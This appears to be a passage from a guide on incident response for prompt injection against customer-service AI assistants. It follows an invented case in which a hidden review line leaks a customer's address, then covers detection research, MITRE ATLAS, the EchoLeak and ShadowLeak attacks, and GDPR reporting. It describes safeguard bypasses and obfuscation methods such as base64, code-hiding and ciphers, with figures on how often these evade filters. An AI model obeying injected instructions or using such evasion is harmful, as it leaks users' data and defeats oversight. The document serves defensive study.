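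Whoever holds the authority must be reachable at three in the morning. OWASP suggests that companies with fewer than 200 employees keep a list of primary and secondary contacts and use an outside partner for 24-hour cover. The shop can't realistically consult a lawyer within 15 minutes at that hour, so it should get legal advice on the likely cases beforehand. It could then let the analyst on duty take any easily reversed step, such as hiding a review or turning off lookup, and require the commander's approval to close the endpoint for longer than half an hour.

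### Saving evidence without prolonging the leak

If the team spends 20 minutes copying records before containing the attack, the shop should expect one more leak, costing $4,000. Turning off lookup first takes perhaps a minute and destroys nothing the investigators need. Copying records first matters mainly before steps that erase data, such as resetting an assistant's memory.

Engineers can take many of these steps without destroying evidence. They can block traffic to a server but leave it running, which preserves any conversations stored only in its memory, and they can disable a credential without deleting the account's history. The shop can therefore stop the harm with reversible steps and copy the evidence it needs before deleting or rebuilding anything.

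Keeping the assistant partly working also lets the team continue collecting evidence. With order lookup disabled, the model may still try to fetch an order when it reads a poisoned review, and the trace will record the failed call. These failed calls can lead the team to poisoned reviews it hasn't found. Closing the endpoint would stop new traces, but some teams will accept this because they can't be sure they have blocked every harmful route.

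### Two services that went off

In January 2024 a customer persuaded the parcel company DPD's chatbot to swear at him and write a poem about how terrible the company was. His screenshots drew more than a million views, according to The Independent's *Delivery firm’s AI chatbot swears at customer and criticises company*. DPD blamed a system update from the day before and told reporters it had "immediately disabled" the AI element, as Fortune (2024) reported. DPD didn't say in its statement how long that took.

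Silicon UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears At Customer* described the shutdown as partial. DPD could also fall back on its human customer service. What the chatbot wrote harmed almost only DPD's reputation, so removing the chatbot's access to a tool would not have helped.

Anthropic also suspended Claude Fable 5 after a bypass, in June 2026, but did so following a government order. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June with classifiers meant to block dangerous cybersecurity work. Amazon researchers bypassed these safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5.

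According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026), who ran a script to test his connection, lost API access at 9:59 pm Eastern time that day. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, about eighteen days after it was suspended.

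The suspension was so broad because Anthropic could not separate the users covered by the order from the rest. The shop would have the same problem if its order tool could not distinguish between customers.

Anthropic considers the bypass minor. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic has an obvious interest in calling the bypass minor. It has since proposed rating jailbreaks on four criteria: how much capability they add, how many tasks they work for, how easy they are to turn into an attack, and how easy they are to find. These criteria help a provider judge a jailbreak before it has harmed anyone, whereas OWASP's categories measure the impact of an incident.

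Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's account, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, a drawback that The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* also reported. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier would handle others.

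### Checks before the service returns

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which gives guidance on shutting down and restarting AI agents. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say that some may also apply to companies that deploy them.

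These practices concern agents that take significant "uninstructed" actions, which neither the operator nor an attacker directed. The agencies class actions caused by a prompt injection as instructed, so the practices do not address prompt injection itself, and the kettle leak falls outside the agencies' definition of a control incident. The TechRadar article, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, criticises this omission. It also objects that the recommended monitoring leaves out the accounts and access tokens through which deployed agents act. Mitiga sells security services, but the kettle case supports this second objection, because the order tool's account was the weak point.

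Much of the advice on shutdown is still useful to the shop. The agencies want operators to build ways to block or stop an agent's activity quickly, and to define in advance responses that software can enforce. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the response as automatically stopping the affected runs, pausing similar agents and revoking any credentials they accessed. For the shop, a similar agent would be any other assistant that reads the same reviews or uses the same order account.

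The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that shutdown policies should also cover monitoring failures. If the shop's tracing stopped working during the attack, the team could no longer count leaks and would have a good reason to turn off lookup until tracing was restored.

Before agents restart, the agencies want operators to confirm that monitoring, logging, limits on outgoing connections and the shutdown mechanism all work. Operators should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, and document the decision to restart and the remaining risk they have accepted. These checks are the same whether or not an attacker instructed the agent.

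NIST plans to update its main incident-response publication, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. It is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another for misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. Prompt injection seems to belong in the first part, so the update may include guidance written for attacks.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends restoring service in phases, with leadership approval at key stages and closer monitoring than usual. Once the shop has tested its fix in the isolated copy, it could turn lookup back on for staff accounts, then for 5% of customers, and search every hour for orders opened by the wrong person. If the fix did nothing, the original three leaks an hour would still fall to 0.15 at that share of traffic, and the shop would have to wait about 20 hours to have a 95% chance of seeing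 at least one. A few hours without a leak would therefore not be enough evidence to open lookup to everyone.

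## Classifying the attack as known or novel

Turning off order lookup stopped the leak, but the shop still has to find out whether the attack was already known. If it was, a control was missing or had failed. Perhaps nobody built a filter for reviews, or an engineer switched it off and forgot to turn it back on. If the attack is novel, the team has to write a new detection, report the attack to the model's provider, and search past logs for earlier uses that no existing alert could have caught.

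A team that mistakes a known attack for a novel one repeats work others have done and may overlook a broken control. Mistaking a novel attack for a known one is usually worse, because the team may skip the log search and never find other people whose addresses leaked.

The team classifies the attack by comparing the stored payload and trace with records of earlier attacks, without re-running the attack on the assistant.

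### What can be new about an attack

An attack can be new in its wording, technique, route into the system or consequence. The technique is the method that gets the model to obey, such as role-play or an unusual encoding. The route is the path the text takes to the model.

Suppose the shop's case file already contains the review with an instruction for assistants to end their answers with "marmalade". The kettle review is worded differently and had a far worse consequence, but it used the same technique (an instruction addressed to AI assistants) and the same route (a product review). The marmalade case was therefore a warning, but someone presumably closed it as a joke without asking why the input filter never examined reviews. The team now has to answer that question and search its logs for other unauthorised lookups.

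The next table compares some possible later attacks with the kettle review.

| Later attack | What is new | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|
| The same line in a toaster review | Nothing | Find out why the existing controls missed it |
| A paraphrase of the line | Wording | Check whether the fix depends on particular words |
| The instruction in an encoding that the model can read | Wording and technique | Decode text before filtering it, and search old reviews for encoded text |
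| The original line in a courier's delivery note | Route | Filter delivery notes, and list other sources that no filter examines |
| A review that asks for a refund | Wording and consequence | Restrict the refund tool, and look for refunds that no customer requested |

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler division between attacks that are new in form and harmful requests that are new in content. A dangerous request rewritten in classical Chinese is new in form, while a plainly worded request for help with gambling is new in content if the filter wasn't trained on gambling. A detector that looks for strange text will miss the gambling request.

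### Matching the payload with past cases

An exact match is the easiest kind to check for. The team hashes the payload and looks for the same hash in its case file. A match shows that the wording is known, but an attacker can prevent one by adding a space.

Cleaning up the text before comparing it with known attacks catches more matches. Akinrele and Gowda convert characters to a standard Unicode form and lower case, remove invisible characters and collapse repeated spaces. The standard form doesn't change a Cyrillic "a" to the identical-looking Latin letter, so the team also needs a table of lookalikes. It should make these changes only to a copy of the payload.

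Embeddings can find paraphrases of known attacks. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a passage, designed so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and lower when the passages have less in common. An embedding model returns only numbers, so an instruction hidden in the passage can't make it take an action such as looking up an order.

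The hidden line might be 20 words in a review of 300, so the embedding of the whole review mostly reflects its opinion of the kettle. Comparing one line at a time avoids this. Encoded text is harder to match because its embedding may reflect the encoding more than the message. Similar topics can also cause false matches, since a shopper who writes that she looked up her order and found it was late uses many of the same words as the attacker.

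Ming and colleagues use embeddings to search for new kinds of harmful content in live traffic. For each conversation *x*, their system finds the ten most similar conversations in the filter's training data and calculates a novelty score:

*s*(*x*) = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over those ten

The score is 0.1 if all ten similarities are 0.9, and 0.4 if they are all 0.6. The system keeps conversations that score above the 99th percentile of the training data's scores. Even if nothing had changed, about 1% of traffic would exceed that threshold, or 10,000 conversations in a million. The system therefore groups similar conversations and passes only groups of at least 30 to analysts, who decide whether each group is a new harm, a harmless change in what customers talk about, or noise.

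A minimum group size of 30 would not suit the shop well. If only five shoppers had retrieved the kettle review, five addresses might have leaked without an analyst seeing any group.

### Asking a classifier what is new

A classifier trained to recognise attacks doesn't show whether an attack is known or novel. A low score may mean that the text is harmless, or that it is an attack unlike any in the training data. Akinrele and Gowda trained one classifier on embeddings, which might be expected to cope with new wording. With false alarms allowed on 1% of harmless prompts, it caught 51% of attacks from the same sources as its training data, but only 19% of those in a mixture of harmful requests and ordinary instructions from other sources.

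They also tried explicit rules that score a prompt's structure. For example, an attempt to override earlier instructions adds 3.6 points, and an imitation of a system message adds 3.1. The rules improved detection only modestly, but they record which patterns matched, so an analyst can group cases by technique. The hidden line in the kettle review might score nothing, because it is a request for an order lookup and the rules count an ordinary tool request only when there is other evidence of an attack.

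Some classifiers are built to recognise unfamiliar input. For *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. The system measures how far each new prompt lies from the centre of each group and flags it as novel if it is far from both. It flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks it had not seen before, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were such jailbreaks.

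The second figure would be much lower on the shop's traffic because attacks are rare there. If the test had equal numbers of novel jailbreaks and familiar prompts, the figures imply that the system flagged about 3% of the familiar prompts. At that rate, a million familiar requests would produce about 30,000 false alarms. The training data also included other jailbreaks as examples of unfamiliar text, which may have made the new ones easier to detect.

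Ming and colleagues doubt that software can reliably detect new jailbreak techniques, because there are so many possible kinds. Sangfor, the security company where several of them work, has people collect new techniques from customers' reports, internal tests, research papers and security forums. They also object that systems like AdaptiveGuard overlook harmful requests in ordinary language. The kettle review supports that objection, since a short instruction in plain English doesn't look unusual. A detector of unfamiliar text helps the team choose which prompts an analyst reads first, but the team shouldn't treat an unflagged attack as known.

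### Looking the attack up in ATLAS and the OWASP Top 10

An analyst can compare an attack with other organisations' catalogues. MITRE ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, lists and numbers techniques for attacking AI systems. Another MITRE catalogue, D3FEND, reprints the definitions, and its entry *Indirect* gives the number AML.T0051.001 to indirect prompt injection, the technique that fits the kettle review.

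AML.T0051.002, *Triggered*, also fits. It covers injections that a user's action or another event sets off, and the hidden line did nothing until a shopper asked about the kettle. Two careful analysts could choose different IDs, and someone who later searched for one would miss cases filed under the other, so the shop should allow more than one ID per case.

Jailbreaks have their own number, AML.T0054. MITRE D3FEND's *LLM Jailbreak* defines them more broadly than many responders would expect, including changes to a model's weights, which no customer of the shop could make.

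A match in ATLAS shows that somebody knew of the technique, but not that attackers use it often or that a defence exists. Since September 2025, ATLAS has also graded the evidence for each technique. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), a grade of "feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.

The catalogue also changes quickly. The September 2025 version had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with industry members contributed more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, and that ATLAS now publishes updates monthly. An attack missing from last year's copy may be in this month's, so the analyst should note which release she searched.

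Mapping each step of an attack is more useful than giving the whole attack a single label. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) did this for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to find techniques that attackers depend on and defenders could therefore block. In the kettle case, defenders could block the lookup of someone else's order, which every version of the attack needs, whatever its wording or route.

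The *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, which OWASP (2026) updated in August, ranks kinds of risk. SC Media lists the new order:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

The kettle leak belongs under the first three. It was a prompt injection, it disclosed a customer's address, and it worked because the order tool had more access than it needed, which OWASP calls excessive agency. These categories help the shop explain the incident to managers and find advice on prevention, but they are too broad to show whether an attack is new, since a new technique could still count as prompt injection.

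OWASP's report also gives a reason not to rely on public incident records. According to Infosecurity Magazine, prompt injection would not make the top ten if the ranking used only the number of recorded incidents. OWASP argues that security teams work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful ones reach a public database. If that is right, these databases will lack many techniques that attackers have tried.

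### What the word "novel" can claim

"Novel" can only mean that the attack is absent from the records someone searched. Another shop may have seen the same review last month and told nobody. The team should therefore record in the case file what it searched and when. The entry below continues the invented record of the kettle case.

| Comparison | Records searched on 10 March | Result |
|---|---|---|
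| Exact match | 412 payloads in the shop's case file, original and cleaned | None |
| Embedding similarity | The same 412, line by line | Closest is the marmalade review, at 0.78; analyst confirms the same technique |
| MITRE ATLAS | Release current on that day | AML.T0051.001 and AML.T0051.002 |
| Provider's advisories | All since the assistant went live | None describing a leak through an order tool |
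| Classification | All of the above | Technique and route known; wording and consequence not found |

A particular guardrail may still fail to block a known technique. Yang and colleagues took 100 plainly worded harmful prompts and disguised each using three previously published techniques. LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used filter model, blocked 72% of the plain prompts, 50% of those in a template that splits the request into pieces, 20% of those hidden in program code, and 12% of those encoded in base64. A team that finds a technique in ATLAS still has to check whether its filter detects it.

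### Learning from one example

Once the team has captured an attack, it can use the payload to train a filter. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a defence could learn from a few successful jailbreaks. It used six published attack strategies, including hiding a harmful request inside a task such as completing a Python script, escalating gradually over several messages, and using ciphers. For each strategy, a language model used the observed examples to generate 1,000 similar attacks with different harmful goals, a step the researchers call "proliferation". They then used the original and generated attacks to update five kinds of defence, which they tested on three models.

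The best defence was an input classifier trained further on these attacks. With one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by 99.6%. It cut the success rate of variants of each strategy by 93.6%. These variants included requests in Morse code, tested on defences that had seen requests in a Caesar cipher or in ASCII codes. Text-matching rules written by a language model did well on attacks of the same kind but much worse on the variants.

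The researchers set the classifier's threshold so that it would refuse no more requests than before, and refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. Generating more attacks from each example helped far more than using a better model to write them.

These results support training on known attacks, but someone has to notice an attack first. Peng and colleagues assume that a later check can identify successful jailbreaks, whereas the shop learned of its leak from a customer. Their variants also came from the researchers, not from attackers trying to get past the updated classifier. The experiment shows that one example can protect against many rewordings and some changes of technique, but not that a filter trained on ciphers would stop an attack based on a completely different idea.

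AdaptiveGuard updates its filter whenever it flags an unfamiliar prompt. It reached its best defence against each new kind of attack after a median of two updates, though the slowest took 38. LlamaGuard's median was four. Updating a filter on new attacks can make it worse at classifying familiar prompts. After all the updates, AdaptiveGuard's median F1 score on familiar prompts was 85%, compared with 80% for the best version of LlamaGuard. The F1 score reflects both missed attacks and false alarms.

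The strongest evidence from real use comes from Ming and colleagues, whose system has updated Sangfor's commercial filter since April 2026. After an analyst confirms a new threat and supplies at least 30 examples, language models generate about 4,000 training conversations, half of them harmless. For a new jailbreak technique, such as writing requests in classical Chinese, the harmless half includes innocent requests in the same form, so that the filter doesn't learn to block everything written that way.

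The system then selects conversations that correct the current filter's mistakes, retrains the filter and tests it. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, while the manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without a person taking over, or seven a month, compared with the three or four that Sangfor's staff used to manage. Sangfor sells the filter and set the standard for success, so independent tests would be welcome. The shop still has to rely on containment until each update is ready.

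Other researchers train filters on new attacks they generate themselves, rather than waiting for attackers. *DARWIN* (2026) does this continuously, using a second system that keeps developing new attacks. Its filter caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe inputs across nine benchmarks. That figure doesn't count false alarms, so a filter that blocked everything would score 100%.

### EchoLeak, from report to fix

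EchoLeak is a well-documented example of how a provider learns of a new attack and how the attack gets an identifier. Researchers at Aim Security found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and documents. An attacker sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When Copilot later retrieved the email, it collected other data the employee could access and put that data into a web request the attacker could read. The employee did not have to click anything.

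*EchoLeak* (2025) describes an attack that got past three guardrails. It evaded Microsoft's filter for prompt injections, used a style of link that Copilot failed to remove, and sent company data out through a Microsoft Teams service that Copilot was allowed to contact. Indirect injection was already known. The attack was novel mainly in its consequence, because the combination let an attacker steal company data through an unopened email.

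*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) begins its timeline in January 2025. Aim's researchers reported the attack to Microsoft privately and published it on 11 June, the day its advisory appeared as CVE-2025-32711 in CVE, a public list of numbered software vulnerabilities. According to the paper, Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers and fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers did not need to install anything.

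EchoLeak's CVE number let everyone refer to the same flaw, but it didn't settle how serious the flaw was. Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high). A CVE number also doesn't identify a technique, so anyone who searched only for that number would have missed EchoLeak's resemblance to an attack called ShadowLeak. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes how ShadowLeak used a hidden instruction in an email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send data from a user's Gmail inbox to an attacker's website.

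ShadowLeak also shows that a log search has to cover the system where the attack ran. The request to the attacker's website came from the provider's servers, so it might leave no trace in the user's browser or on the company's network. A customer would need the provider's records to find out whether the attack had happened. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and the provider fixed it in early August.

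### Whether to publish the payload

Responders disagree over whether to publish the exact text of an attack after the provider has fixed the flaw it exploited. Defenders want the text because a description isn't enough to test a filter. Ming and colleagues complain that most papers on new jailbreaks don't release test data, and they published nine test sets themselves. Some defences also depend on public examples. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that regularly searches for new jailbreak datasets and adds their prompts and responses to its records of known attacks.

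Attackers can use the same data. Akinrele and Gowda cite a study of more than 1,400 jailbreak prompts that found many worked on more than one model, so a payload published after one provider's fix may still work on another provider's model. The proliferation method from *Rapid Response* would also let an attacker turn one published example into a thousand variants.

Publishing only the technique is a compromise. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends sharing anonymised descriptions of attackers' methods as part of learning from an incident. GuardrailAgent can use such descriptions, because it summarises new research papers into entries on attack strategies. But a good description may be enough for a skilled attacker to recreate the attack, and a small team may not be able to turn it into a test.

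Secrecy helps more when the payload would be harder to reinvent. Anyone who knows that assistants read reviews could write something like the kettle line in a minute, so withholding it protects very little. The shop could publish it with an invented order number, since the real one belongs to a customer. But if a long jailbreak reliably produces weapons instructions from several companies' models, responders should send it only to the providers and to defenders those providers trust.

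EchoLeak's discoverers could wait for Microsoft before publishing because one company controlled the fix. No single company can fix every assistant that reads product reviews, so waiting until everyone is safe would mean never publishing. The shop can reasonably tell its provider at once, share the technique after closing its own leak, and set a date for releasing a harmless version of the payload.

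### Who must be told

The provider should get the payload, the request identifiers and the shop's classification, including the list of records it searched. The provider can then look for the same attack against other clients.

If the shop handles the personal data of people in the European Union, it may also have to report a breach to a regulator. Article 33 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires a company that controls personal data to notify its data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. The company doesn't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone's rights or freedoms at risk. If a breach is likely to create a high risk, Article 34 also requires the company to tell the people affected. A provider that processes data on the shop's behalf must notify the shop without undue delay.

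In the kettle case, suppose an investigator confirms at 18:00 on 9 March that the leaked address belongs to a real customer. The shop then has until 18:00 on 12 March to report the breach, and weekends count. It can't delay the report until it has decided whether the attack is novel, but the law allows it to report what it knows and send the rest later. The log search affects what it has to report, because a leak of one address to one helpful customer is less serious than a leak of fifty. Even if the shop decides it needn't notify anyone, it must document the breach.

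The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend the deadline to 96 hours and limit reports to high-risk breaches. That proposal was separate from the AI Act changes described below. A company should plan for 72 hours unless its regulator confirms that the rule has changed.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices. These are incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The system's provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure. A shop's support assistant would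 not normally count as high-risk, so the kettle leak would probably fall under the GDPR alone.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Older guides give the previous start date of 2 August 2026. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so a company with a high-risk system should ask a lawyer whether it already has to report incidents. Companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty, under Article 55, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, so the shop's provider may have to file a report even when the shop does not.
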